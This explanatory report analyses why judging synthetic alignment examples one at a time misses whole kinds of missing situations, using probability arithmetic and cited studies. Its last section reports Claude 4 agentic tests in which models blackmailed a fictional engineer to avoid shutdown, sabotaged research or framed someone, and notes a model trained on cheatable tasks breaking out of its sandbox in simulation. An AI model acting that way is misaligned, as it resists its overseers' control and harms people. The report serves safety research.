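# Why item-by-item judging misses omissions in self-generated alignment data

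## How a model writes and checks its own alignment data

Alignment data is the training material developers use to shape a language model's values and conduct, such as sample conversations in which an assistant declines to help with a fraud, or stories about an AI that tells the truth even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. People used to write most of this data, but language models now write much of it. The model that writes the examples (the generator) is often the same model that later trains on them, or a close relative, and the examples are then called self-generated alignment data. Models also do most of the checking. They score, filter or correct the examples one at a time, a practice called item-level judging. This catches bad examples but doesn't reveal which examples the generator never wrote.

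Suppose a developer asks a model to write 10,000 ethical dilemmas, each with a good answer. In one, a nurse suspects a colleague of stealing medication. In another, a manager has to write a reference for someone she would not rehire. A second model reads each dilemma with its answer and passes all 10,000. Its verdicts are accurate, because the answers are honest and careful. But in every dilemma the assistant is advising a person who asked for help, so there are no examples of it acting alone with tools, such as when it has access to a company's email and nobody is watching. Users may put the trained model in that position within a week of release, and the review would not have warned the developer about the omission. This example is invented, but *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap of this kind in the safety training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models.

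### From principles to training

The method goes back to two papers from December 2022. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started with 175 hand-written tasks, had the language model GPT-3 write about 52,000 similar instructions, and then trained GPT-3 on the result. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) applied a similar idea to values. They wrote a short list of principles and gave a model prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. The model then criticised each reply against a principle and rewrote it. For example, when asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, it first recommended an app. It then criticised this reply as an invasion of the neighbour's privacy and rewrote it to advise against the break-in. The researchers trained the model on the revisions. The model then compared pairs of answers, and its preferences supplied the reward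 for a further round of training. Crowdworkers had written many of the prompts, so people still supplied some of the situations in the data.

That human contribution has since shrunk. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training (the training that follows a model's first pass over a large body of text), Lambert lists ways to use models: they can write prompts and responses, label preferences and filter data for quality. Feedback from models has become the default, partly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a preference label costs one to ten dollars or more from a human and less than a cent from a model. The large laboratories still collect human preferences and guard them as a competitive advantage.

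Anthropic has also replaced its earlier constitution, a list of standalone rules, with a long document that gives reasons (Nolan, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, January 21, 2026). According to Anthropic, Claude uses the new constitution to write conversations, responses and rankings of responses, which can be used to train later Claude models.

Details differ between developers, but a current pipeline runs roughly like this:

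1. People write the principles. Anthropic has its constitution and OpenAI its safety specifications. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, managed with about ten first-person statements for each personality they wanted to instil.
2. A model writes the prompts. In the pipeline of Kutasov and colleagues, Claude reads the constitution and a summary of the behaviour that worries the developers, and lists the principles that bear on it. For each principle it proposes types of prompt, for each type a scenario, and from the scenario it writes what the user will say.
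3. A model writes the responses, usually with the relevant principles in front of it. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the developers then strip the principles out of the example, so that the trained model has to learn to apply them without the reminder.
4. A fresh copy of the model criticises and rewrites. It may repair the prompt (real users seldom introduce themselves by name) as well as the response.
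5. A model scores the finished examples, and the developers discard those that fall short.
6. The target model trains on what remains.

The same model can generate, rewrite and score alignment data. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) used Claude Opus 5 for all three roles and produced about 18,000 documents from Claude's constitution. They chose it because Anthropic regarded it as its most aligned model at the time. That is a good reason to trust its answers and scores, but it is little evidence that the model would think of every situation worth asking about.

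Every step after the second works only on what the second step produced. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a survey of such pipelines, notes that alignment operates only on sampled responses, so the sampling step limits which behaviours can enter training. The same holds one stage earlier, for prompts. For example, after a first round of training, Maiya and colleagues' model wrote 12,000 transcripts about its own character, 10,000 of them from just ten prompts, such as a request for a long encyclopedia-style biography of itself. Maiya and colleagues wanted the model to fill in details of its character that the written principles had left open, but any details it did not generate stayed open.

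Developers try to avoid sameness in the data. For documents about the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues have Claude propose a hundred types of document and split these into several thousand subtypes before it starts writing. They also give it a list of names it overuses, including Chen and Sarah, and forbid it to use them. These steps make the output much more varied, but the model still proposes the types and subtypes itself.

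### Judges, critics and auditors

A judge model sees a prompt with one response, or two side by side, along with a principle or scoring guide, and returns a score, verdict or preference. Some judges now use rubrics, which are checklists that a model writes separately for each prompt. In Lambert's sample instructions for writing a rubric, the top category is for facts so essential that an answer without them is invalid. A judge with a good rubric can therefore notice that an answer left something out, but only for prompts that are already in the dataset.

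Judges are known to favour longer answers, answers in first position, and answers from their own model family. Song's survey lists the usual remedies, which are to correct for length, swap the order of the answers, and use a judge from another family. These remedies make the scores fairer but don't add any examples to the data.

A critic model sees much the same material and returns prose, typically a list of faults followed by a corrected version. Kutasov and colleagues publish the instructions for a critic that reviews documents about the constitution. It should not mark a document down for being incomplete, because each is "only meant to focus on one small part" of the constitution, but it should make sure that nothing important is missing from that part. This is sensible, since a document that tried to cover every principle would be a poor one. But a separate check is then needed to see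 whether the documents together cover every principle, and none of the five layers in the published pipeline reviews the collection as a whole.

Nobody can read everything, so a human auditor labels a sample and the developer estimates an error rate from the labels. For Self-Instruct, one of the researchers checked 200 examples from a set of 52,000. In 92 percent the instruction described a valid task, in 58 percent the output was acceptable, and 54 percent passed on every question. These rates are useful, but each question on the form (is the task valid, is the input appropriate, is the output correct) concerned a single example. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* that standard human evaluation does not measure diversity, because people rate texts singly or in pairs.

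An attentive reader of a sample can easily notice patterns that appear too often. For example, Anthropic complains in its guidance to Claude that too many of the generated system prompts (the standing instructions to an assistant) begin with "You are". But nothing in the sample shows what is missing, so the reader needs a list of what should be there to notice an omission.

### Commission and omission

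An error of commission is something wrong in an example, such as a false claim or a cruel remark. An omission is something missing that should be there. Medicine has long distinguished the two, and *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scores them separately in models' answers to medical questions. Those answers aren't alignment data, but they show the difference well.

In one of the scenarios, a patient has taken alprazolam, a sedative, three times a day for three years. Their psychiatrist has retired, their next appointment is six weeks away, and they have ten days of pills left. The patient knows that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and asks how to reduce the dose. In all five graded replies, Claude Opus warned against stopping abruptly, listed danger signs, suggested ways to get a temporary prescription, and declined to give a tapering schedule. When the question about the same case came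 from a psychiatrist, all five replies included a schedule. On a scale of omission harm from 0 to 4, the replies to the patient averaged 2.0 and those to the psychiatrist 0.2. A reviewer who looked only for harmful statements would have had no reason to flag the replies to the patient, because their fault was the missing schedule.

This is an omission inside one item. A reviewer can find it in principle, because they can see the question and it implies what a full answer needs, but in practice this is harder than finding a wrong statement. Gringras compared a judge model with a more structured evaluation based on a physician's protocol. Of 551 answers in which the structured evaluation found some omission harm, the judge scored 477 at zero for omission harm. Two physicians who graded 100 answers with the judge's rubric agreed with the judge about as well as with each other, or better, so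 a poor judge does not explain the missed harm. Gringras attributes it to the rubric, which allows at most 1 point of omission harm for a refusal that refers the user to usable help.

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) found a related difficulty in human judgments. It collected judgments from 599 annotators on how AI agents handle private information. Each annotator read a short scenario, the user's instruction and two candidate messages, then marked whether each message leaked something sensitive and whether it omitted something the task required. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, was 0.56 for leaks and 0.12 for omissions. Most of that gap is a statistical effect of how rarely annotators marked an omission, and raw agreement was similar, at 78 percent for leaks and 76 percent for omissions. The annotators did not see the long record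 of emails and files the agent had drawn from, so they judged omissions largely by using the other message as a reference.

An omission in the dataset is a different thing. Here every example may be complete, and a whole kind of example is absent. Take the 10,000 dilemmas again. They could lack:

- a situation, as when the assistant never acts alone with tools;
- a viewpoint, as when dozens of dilemmas concern the care of an ageing parent and all the answers treat it as a matter of individual choice, never as a duty that the family settles together;
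- a value conflict. Anthropic's constitution offers guidance on balancing honesty with compassion. The dilemmas might set honesty against loyalty to an employer four hundred times and never include the widower who asks whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved his wife.

No single answer is at fault in any of these cases. An answer about an ageing parent may reasonably take one view, and it would be odd to reject it because dozens of other answers take the same view.

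Researchers have documented milder cases, in which the data were skewed but not missing a category entirely. When GPT-3 wrote examples for a task of detecting grammatical errors, Wang and colleagues found that it mostly wrote grammatical sentences. Each was a valid example, but a model also needs to see errors to learn the task. They instead had GPT-3 list the possible labels first and then write an input for each. In PrivacyAlign, all three generators produced far too many scenarios about health, so Tamber and colleagues added a filter for health scenarios and limited each domain to a quarter of the data. Enforcing that limit requires counting scenarios across the whole pool, which can't be done by judging each scenario separately.

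### Missing from what?

Coverage is the share of the content a dataset should contain that it actually contains. Measuring it requires a reference outside the dataset that defines what belongs there. This can be a list of situations, a set of principles, or a reference corpus, which is a body of text, usually written by people, used for comparison. Coverage depends on the reference, so the same dataset can have more than one correct coverage figure. The 10,000 dilemmas may cover every entry in a list of topics such as work, family, health and money, but they cover only one of the four entries in a list of ways people deploy assistants (giving advice, drafting text, using tools under supervision, and using tools alone).

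Le Bronnec and colleagues adapted precision and recall from the evaluation of generated images to text. Precision is the share of generated texts that fall inside the reference distribution, and recall is the share of the reference distribution that the generated texts cover. In their example, the reference consists of world news and sport articles. A collection of only world news has high precision because every article belongs, but poor recall because sport is missing. A collection that mixes world news, sport, business and technology has high recall but poor precision. One widely used single-number measure gave the two collections almost the same score. In their tests on language models, training for chat raised precision and lowered recall, so the models that produce the most acceptable text may also produce the least varied text.

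Low recall can harm the trained model even when precision does not drop. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (Wang, Manole and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of measures, fidelity and diversity, and tests them on model-written sets of school mathematics problems. The sets were about equally faithful to the reference problems, but some captured less of their variety, and models trained on those sets scored lower on a held-out test. The experiment does not measure the equivalent loss for values and conduct, which would be harder to see because they lack a test as clear as the one for mathematics.

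Some measures of diversity use no reference and compare the texts in a collection only with one another. These can expose repetition but not omissions. A collection of 10,000 varied requests for advice would score well even if it contained nothing else, and Le Bronnec and colleagues point out that a model that produced random words would get a perfect score on one such measure. To identify what is missing, a developer needs a reference, which can have gaps of its own. If the developer's list of deployments doesn't include an assistant acting alone, the 10,000 requests for advice will look complete.

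## Why checking each item cannot reveal what is missing

A judge that reads one example at a time can keep, discard or score each one, but none of these actions adds a situation that the generator left out. We can use basic probability to state this limit precisely and show where it stops applying.

### The support argument

Let x be one finished example, such as a dilemma with its answer, and let q(x) be the probability that the generator writes x on a given draw. The judge accepts x with probability a(x). The chance that the generator writes x and the judge then accepts it is q(x)·a(x). Summing this product over every possible example gives Z, the share of all drafts that the judge accepts. Dividing by Z turns the products back into probabilities, so the kept data follow

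p(x) = q(x)·a(x) / Z

This mathematics describes rejection sampling, in which a developer generates many candidates, keeps those that pass a check and trains on them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rejection sampling as one of the most common and least documented methods of preference training. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) gives the same formula for data that pass a filter.

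If q(x) is zero, p(x) is zero for every possible judge, even one that would have given x the highest score, because the generator never produces x for the judge to score. Filtering can shrink the generator's support, which is the set of examples with q(x) above zero, but cannot enlarge it. The same is true of whole types of example. Let q(T) be the combined probability of all dilemmas in which an assistant acts alone with tools. If q(T) is zero, no judge can add such a dilemma to the data.

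When a type of dilemma does appear, judging only scales the number of examples by the acceptance rate for that type. If the generator writes 400 dilemmas about giving advice for every one about acting alone, and the judge accepts both kinds at the same rate, the kept data will have the same 400 to 1 ratio, even if every verdict was correct.

An average quality score has the same weakness, because it includes only the examples in the dataset. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them valid. The original model produces the valid outputs with probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. Discarding the invalid outputs raises these to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and raises the average score to 1. But a model that always produced the first output would also score 1, even though it would never produce the other two valid outputs.

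Training a model directly on the score, instead of filtering its outputs, can narrow the range further. Dymetman compares two imperfect models in the same example. One stays close to the filtered proportions, and 93 percent of its outputs are valid. The other produces valid outputs 98 percent of the time but puts 88 percent of its probability on a single output. Such training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If that penalty is small enough, the narrower model scores better on the training objective.

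q(x) is seldom exactly zero. A language model builds text from small pieces called tokens, and the function that computes their probabilities gives each one a value above zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that every finite text therefore has a nonzero probability, although many correct answers are so improbable that no realistic number of samples would produce them. When developers exclude unlikely tokens, however, any text that needs an excluded token has a probability of exactly zero. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) describes two common ways to exclude them, which are to keep only the k most likely tokens at each step or to keep the smallest set whose combined probability passes a threshold.

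A run of N examples will contain N·q(T) examples of type T on average, and this expected count is what matters to a developer. If the generator writes a type once in a million draws, a run of 10,000 yields 0.01 examples on average, and about 99 runs in 100 contain none. In practice, "the generator never writes it" means that the expected count is close to zero.

The generator's instructions also affect q. Asking for dilemmas about an assistant acting alone could raise their probability from one in a million to nearly one, but only if someone thinks to ask for them.

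### What a sample can show

*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes models supplying most of the data in alignment datasets while people concentrate on seed examples and spot checks. With a spot check, people can detect a high error rate by reading a few examples, but they are much worse at detecting whether a rare type of example is present.

Suppose one type of situation makes up 0.1 percent of a dataset the size of Self-Instruct's, or 52 of 52,000 examples. An auditor who reads 200 random examples, as one of Self-Instruct's researchers did, has an 82 percent chance (0.999^200) of seeing none of them. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the auditor would have to read about 3,000 examples.

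Suppose a second dataset lacks the type altogether but is otherwise the same as this one. In 82 percent of audits of the first dataset, the auditor's 200 examples include none of the type, so even a more careful reading would not show which dataset they came from.

An auditor who checks n examples and finds none of a given type can still put an upper limit on that type's share of the dataset. The standard 95 percent limit, which Wu and colleagues apply to unsolved mathematics questions, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. After 200 examples the limit is about 1.5 percent, so a dataset of 52,000 could still contain anywhere from zero to about 770 examples of the type. The auditor can set even this weak limit only for a type they thought to look for.

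When data contains many rare types, a sample will usually miss some of them. If a hundred types each make up 0.1 percent of the data, an audit of 200 items will find about 18 of them and miss the other 82. Good–Turing estimation can estimate what share of the data belongs to the unseen types, but it can't identify them.

Filtering can make a rare type rarer still. Say the judge accepts common types 95 percent of the time and the rare type 50 percent of the time. The rare type's share of the kept data is then

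0.001 × 0.50 / (0.001 × 0.50 + 0.999 × 0.95) = 0.00053

or about 0.05 percent. An audit of 200 now misses the type 90 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance of seeing it takes about 5,700 examples. The acceptance rates are invented, though a preference for common arguments, which the section on debate essays covers, would produce a gap of this kind.

Even a fair judge can accept unusual cases less often, because generators make more mistakes on them. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) found this with synthetic patient data in *CasualSynth*. They drew combinations of medical facts from a causal model, had a language model write each one up, and used an automatic checker to test whether the text matched the facts. On the first attempt, Llama-3.1-70B passed on 82 percent of typical combinations and 18 percent of atypical ones. The checker applied the same rule to both, but the model tended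 to replace unusual facts with more familiar ones. Discarding the failed texts would have removed mostly unusual patients.

Alignment judges usually have no list of facts to check against, so the figures do not apply to them. The mechanism might still apply if a generator's first drafts of unfamiliar dilemmas tend to be clumsier than its drafts of familiar ones.

### Changing the judge

A judge from another company, or a panel of judges, can make the scores fairer, but it leaves q(x) in the formula unchanged and only replaces a(x) with a different acceptance probability, b(x). *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the same point about a method that draws several responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the generator and the number of draws stay the same, the candidates have the same distribution whichever reward model is used to choose among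 them.

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes model-written training data on how an AI agent should grant permissions to its subagents. The judge, GLM-5.2, found at least one error in each of 1,542 examples and passed 2,871. To check the judge, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 100 examples from the unfiltered data, with the same criteria. The two models agreed on 91 percent of the overall decisions, which is decent evidence that the verdicts don't depend much on which of the two models is the judge. But both evaluated only what the generator had written, so they would have agreed just as well if an important kind of permission request had been missing.

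The researchers also counted the kept examples by field, and the fields ranged from software engineering to documentation. This shows that filtering left more than one field, but it doesn't show whether a field was missing from the start.

The table below applies several rules to the example of 52 rare cases in 52,000. It assumes that the panel's three judges decide independently and each have the same acceptance rates as the single judge.

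| Rule for keeping an example | Common types accepted | Rare type accepted | Expected rare examples kept | Rare type's share of kept data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 100% | 52 | 0.10% |
| One judge | 95% | 50% | 26 | 0.05% |
| Majority of three judges | 99% | 50% | 26 | 0.05% |
| All three judges must agree | 86% | 12.5% | 6.5 | 0.01% |
| A judge that strongly favours the rare type | 10% | 100% | 52 | 0.99% |

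Requiring unanimity makes the loss worse, because each example must pass three judgments. A judge that favours the rare type can raise its share almost tenfold, but only by rejecting nine tenths of the other examples. No rule can keep more than the 52 rare examples the generator wrote. If it had written none, the last two columns would be all zeros.

Independent judges are still useful. Li, Sun and Deng argue that a model trained only on its own output, with no outside signal, cannot gain information about its task, while an independent judge adds information by choosing which outputs to keep. When they repeatedly trained a judge model on its own earlier verdicts, it accepted fewer and fewer responses until it rejected nearly all of them, although the responses had not changed. A fixed outside judge guards against this drift. But the information it adds is about which of the available outputs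 are good, and Li, Sun and Deng note that selection also needs a varied pool to select from.

### When a judge does more than judge

The support argument applies to judges that only accept or reject examples. It can fail for critics that rewrite them. Let K(x′|x) be the probability that a critic turns example x into example x′. The probability of x′ in the rewritten data is then the sum of q(x)·K(x′|x) over all originals x. This sum can be positive even when q(x′) is zero, so rewriting can produce an example that the generator would never have written.

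How much this helps depends on what the critic changes. In Constitutional AI, the critic rewrote the reply and left the prompt alone, so the mix of situations stayed the same. A critic that makes prompts more realistic may delete a user's self-introduction, but the user will still be asking for advice. A critic that makes larger changes could turn a question about a colleague's false expenses into a scene where the assistant discovers them while doing the accounts. That would be a new situation, but the critic would need some reason to introduce it.

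Cheng and colleagues show how much rewriting can recover when the reason to rewrite comes from outside. After a failed attempt, their system prompted the model again with the fact it had got wrong. Within ten attempts, success on atypical patients rose from 18 to 88 percent for Llama-3.1-70B and from 5 to 58 percent for the smaller Llama-3-8B. The system also logged the cases that still failed, so its users could see what was missing. This was possible because the causal model had specified each patient before the language model wrote anything. If no one has specified that the data should include an assistant acting alone, the critic has no failed attempt to correct.

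*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of judge models on seven public datasets, found that judges miss defects when the evidence lies outside what they can see. Automatically revising text based on unreliable criticism can also make it worse. The study recommends checking revisions with something outside the loop between judge and writer.

A developer may also ask the critic to propose situations that the dataset lacks. This can help a great deal, because if the proposals are added to the dataset, a type of situation is missing only when both models fail to write it. But the critic is now a second generator with its own q(x) and its own gaps, and judging its proposals one at a time won't reveal those gaps. The critic can run out of suggestions while the dataset still lacks situations that neither model writes, so running out is only weak evidence that the dataset is complete.

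A judge could also read many examples together. Shown 200 dilemmas at once, it might point out that they are all requests for advice. This would be an informal coverage audit rather than item-level judging, with the judge's own sense of what belongs as the reference. The section on answer keys takes up the empirical question of how well models notice absences, but the sampling arithmetic applies to them as it does to people. A random batch of 200 has an 82 percent chance of containing no examples of a type that makes up 0.1 percent of the data, so the judge may report a type as missing when it is only rare. Reading all 52,000 examples in 260 batches would distinguish missing types from rare ones only if something combined the 260 reports.

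Some filters check examples one at a time but also take the rest of the dataset into account. For example, a filter can reject examples that closely resemble ones it has already accepted. This reduces repetition and can raise the share of rare types, but the filter can still only select from what the generator wrote.

### The omitted-mode law

The arithmetic of the audit also appears in work on simulations. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, studied programs that language models write to simulate a physical system, so that a planner can test actions before taking them. The model writes the program from a sample of recorded runs, and the program passes if it reproduces them. In one test, the system was a cart on a track with a wall, and a program that left out the wall would be exactly right until the cart reached it.

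If each run hits the wall with probability r, the chance that N independent runs all miss it is (1 − r)^N. Moving the wall further away lowered r from about 0.32 to 0.0024. At r = 0.0024, a sample of 40 runs contains no collision 91 percent of the time. Testing the finished program on 40 fresh runs raises N to 80, which lowers the chance of missing the wall in both samples to 83 percent. Rechecking the original 40 runs with a stricter tolerance would not help, since the program is already exact on them.

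Aguilar Martín also proves that, when the sample contains no collision, no score based only on the sampled points can distinguish a program with the wall from one without it. A preference for the correct program has to come from prior knowledge or a specification of the system. This result parallels, in simulation, the example of the two datasets that look the same in 82 percent of audits.

A planner using a program without the wall drove the cart into the wall and stayed stuck there in every episode. When the sample did include collisions, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts on simple systems of this kind, so most of the failures there came from missing evidence. On harder systems, where the obstacle was a region of a plane, none of 156 attempts recovered the rule even though the evidence was in the sample.

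The formula applies to any audit that picks examples at random. It applies less neatly to generation, because a pipeline may draw thousands of examples from a handful of prompts, as Maiya and colleagues did, and such draws are not independent. Aguilar Martín shows that the chance of missing the event is still a product of terms (1 − r_i), where r_i is the chance that draw i produces the event if every earlier draw missed it. But the developer can't calculate these values from the type's overall frequency. The consequences of an omission carry over even less well, because a program without a wall is certain to be wrong at the wall, whereas a language model may behave well in situations that its alignment data never covered.

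### Filtering over repeated rounds

Developers often train a model on filtered data and then use that model to generate the next dataset, so small differences in acceptance rates can build up. In the earlier example, the judge accepted the rare type about half as often as the common types. If each new model reproduced its training data perfectly and the same judge filtered its output, five rounds would reduce the rare type from 52 examples in 52,000 to about 2. Real training is messier, but the calculation shows how a gap can open without any single round looking alarming.

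*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses repeated filtering in linear regression, where the task is to estimate an unknown set of numbers from noisy data. In each round, the current estimate is used to generate new data, a verifier rejects points that conflict with its approximate knowledge, and the remaining points produce the next estimate. One round can improve the estimate, because a good verifier reduces noise more than it increases bias. Over many rounds, with enough data, the estimate converges to the centre of the verifier's knowledge. If the verifier is slightly wrong, the estimate ends up wrong in the same way. A stricter verifier makes the estimate converge faster but does not correct this error.

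This seems to contradict the support argument, since the verifier's knowledge does enter the model, but the experiment was designed so that no part of the problem could go missing. Yi and colleagues chose the inputs themselves and kept the same number of data points in every direction after filtering. In alignment terms, they fixed the list of situations and let the judge influence only the answers. Their test on news summaries lacked this safeguard. The model summarised articles from an existing collection, but the verifier kept only the best-scoring eighth of the summaries in each round, so it could drop whole articles from the training data.

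Their experiment with images of handwritten digits is closer to the problem of coverage. They trained an image generator on 500 real digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. The images improved greatly but remained somewhat worse than those of a generator trained on 60,000 real digits. Yi and colleagues attribute the remaining difference partly to the limited variety of the first 500 images and partly to the verifier, which disproportionately rejected forms that were harder to generate. They also expected easy digits to crowd out the others, so they kept the best tenth of the images for each digit separately. This quota was easy to set because there are ten known digits, but there is no agreed list of the situations in which an assistant's values matter.

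Earlier work found a related loss of variety in language models. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models answer school mathematics questions, judge their own answers and train on those they accepted. The benefit of the filter fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models of 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The researchers also measured how often at least one of k attempts at a question was correct. Over the rounds, this rate rose for small k but fell for large k, so the models became more reliable on some questions and lost the ability to solve others. Song and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to recognise rare correct answers.

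Wu and colleagues later found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised first-attempt success from 12 to 96 percent. The original model could already solve every question given 2,048 attempts, so training had made rare successes common. Across a wider set of questions in mathematics, coding, science and other subjects, one trained model solved 48 that the original had failed in thousands of attempts, but failed 175 that the original had solved.

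These experiments used tasks with checkable answers, and most held the questions fixed, so they show how selection can narrow a model's answers but provide less evidence about how a generator's choice of situations changes over time. The narrowing also depends on the training method. Wu and colleagues trained the same model on the same mathematics dataset in two ways. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of questions the model could solve on four of six benchmarks, while supervised training on worked examples kept or increased the number on all six.

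## Claude 4: safety training that lacked tool use

In 2025 Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models as agents, which act through tools such as an email account without a person approving each step. In some fictional scenarios the models blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic later blamed this mainly on a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues support this explanation but also show its limits.

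The diagnosis concerns what the Claude 4 safety data covered, regardless of whether people or models wrote it. The follow-up experiments are more relevant to this report because Claude wrote the examples and a model filtered them one at a time.

### The blackmail tests

In one scenario, the model handles email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the messages that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. It can threaten to expose the affair or let the wipe go ahead. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that they couldn't pursue the goal if they were shut down, so they had to use whatever leverage they had. Claude Opus 4, the most capable model in the family, used blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs.

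These rates aren't estimates of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use, where Anthropic knew of no such case at the time of the original study. In that study, Anthropic deliberately left the models no harmless way to reach their goals, and it found that they preferred ethical methods when they had them. But the tests showed that safety training that worked in conversation could fail once the same model had tools and a goal of its own.

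Kutasov and colleagues measured progress with three tests of this kind, called honeypots because each offers a tempting chance to misbehave. The model could blackmail someone in one, sabotage research in another and frame someone for a crime in the third. Claude Sonnet 4, the mid-sized model in the family, misbehaved an average of 22 percent of the time across the three. Most of the experiments below start from that rate.

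### Three explanations

Anthropic considered three possible causes:

- The safety training rewarded the wrong behaviour by accident.
- Training for other abilities had side effects on the model's conduct.
- The safety training had gaps, and in situations it did not cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from its first pass over a large body of text, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people.

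Kutasov and colleagues concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible. The vast majority of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless was chat without tool use. Such data had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat.

When a smaller model was given a scaled-down version of the training that concentrated on safety data, its misalignment fell slightly and then levelled off early. If the safety rewards had encouraged blackmail, misalignment should have risen.

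In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Safety training had apparently influenced how the model played Claude more than how it played other AIs in dramatic stories.

Finally, they trained a base model, which had only been pretrained, on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that behave well. They then gave it the same general chat training as a comparison model. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less, so changing how a model predicts AIs will behave can change how it acts as an agent.

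The evidence is good but not conclusive. Stories might improve behaviour whatever caused the problem, so the improvement doesn't establish the cause. The scaled-down run is more direct evidence against faulty safety rewards as the cause, but it concentrated on safety data, so it provides little evidence about the side effects of training for other abilities.

Later work shows that such side effects can be serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies defective training tasks, which a model can cheat on or cannot solve honestly, as a disproportionately large source of misbehaviour. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 collections of tasks that allowed cheating, the model tended, in simulations, to break out of its restricted environment and attack other systems. Filling gaps in the safety data would therefore not remove every cause of misconduct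 in agents, though this does not overturn the diagnosis of Claude 4.

### Filtering for the right behaviour

To supply the missing situations, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar in structure to the honeypot tests. In each, an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They sampled responses and used a judge model to keep only the transcripts in which the assistant did not act unethically. This left about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens.

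Every transcript showed acceptable behaviour in a situation much like the tests. Yet training on them lowered misalignment only from 22 to 15 percent.

Filtering with a preference model did even worse. A preference model predicts which responses people would prefer, and developers use its scores as rewards in training. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the one they used, like Claude itself, was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in this setting. If so, the judge shared the generator's weakness, and filtering by its scores could not correct it.

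The researchers then kept the same kind of scenario but improved the responses. They generated the responses with a system prompt that told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, to act openly within society's rules and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training and again kept only transcripts in which the assistant turned down the opportunity to misbehave. The best version reduced misalignment to about 3 percent. Some of the comparisons were repeated with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and gave similar results, so the number of transcripts does not explain the difference.

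Two of the published responses show the effect of the extra instructions. In one, written without them, an assistant that inspects damaged fishing vessels is competing with a rival system for the work, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. The assistant writes at length about the contest and the rival's safety record, then briefly declines to sabotage it because that would compromise its own integrity. In the other, written with the instructions, an assistant could falsify performance data to win an unfair comparison. It explains why falsification would be wrong, agrees that the comparison is flawed, and plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. A judge that checked only for sabotage or falsification would pass both responses.

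The improvement from 15 to 3 percent came from better responses, which suggests that coverage was not the whole problem. Both datasets contained the kind of situation missing from the original safety training, and both showed the assistant refusing, but the responses in the weaker dataset lacked good reasoning. An item-level judge could have checked for that reasoning if the developers had known to ask for it. Still, instructions that made good reasoning common were probably more useful than a stricter filter.

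### Training close to the test

Coverage mattered more on Anthropic's automated assessment, in which a model looks for misconduct across a wider range of simulated situations than the honeypots cover. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to the honeypots taught the model to behave well in those scenarios but did not improve its results on this assessment, which they had kept separate from the training data.

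The same pattern appeared in a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Those models differed from Sonnet 4.5 in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the scenarios.

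Training a model on scenarios similar to a test also makes the test less useful. A low blackmail rate is normally some evidence of how a model handles other conflicts between its goals and its instructions, but after such training it may show only that the model was trained on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it can hide misalignment without doing much to reduce it.

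The researchers tested the suspected gap more directly by modifying reinforcement learning environments, each of which gives a model a task and scores the result. The original safety environments covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request or an attempt to trick the model, with a short system prompt or none. The researchers added tool descriptions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances where helping with the harmful request might seem acceptable. They kept the user's message the same.

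The tools were never useful for the task, and a person was always in the conversation, so the new environments still did not resemble the honeypots. Even so, adding these environments to the training mix made honeypot scores improve noticeably faster. Kutasov and colleagues describe the gain as small but significant. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

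Reviewing the original environments by topic would probably have shown good coverage, because the topics were already diverse. But the situations varied too little in form, such as whether the model had tools and how its instructions described its role.

### The difficult-advice dataset

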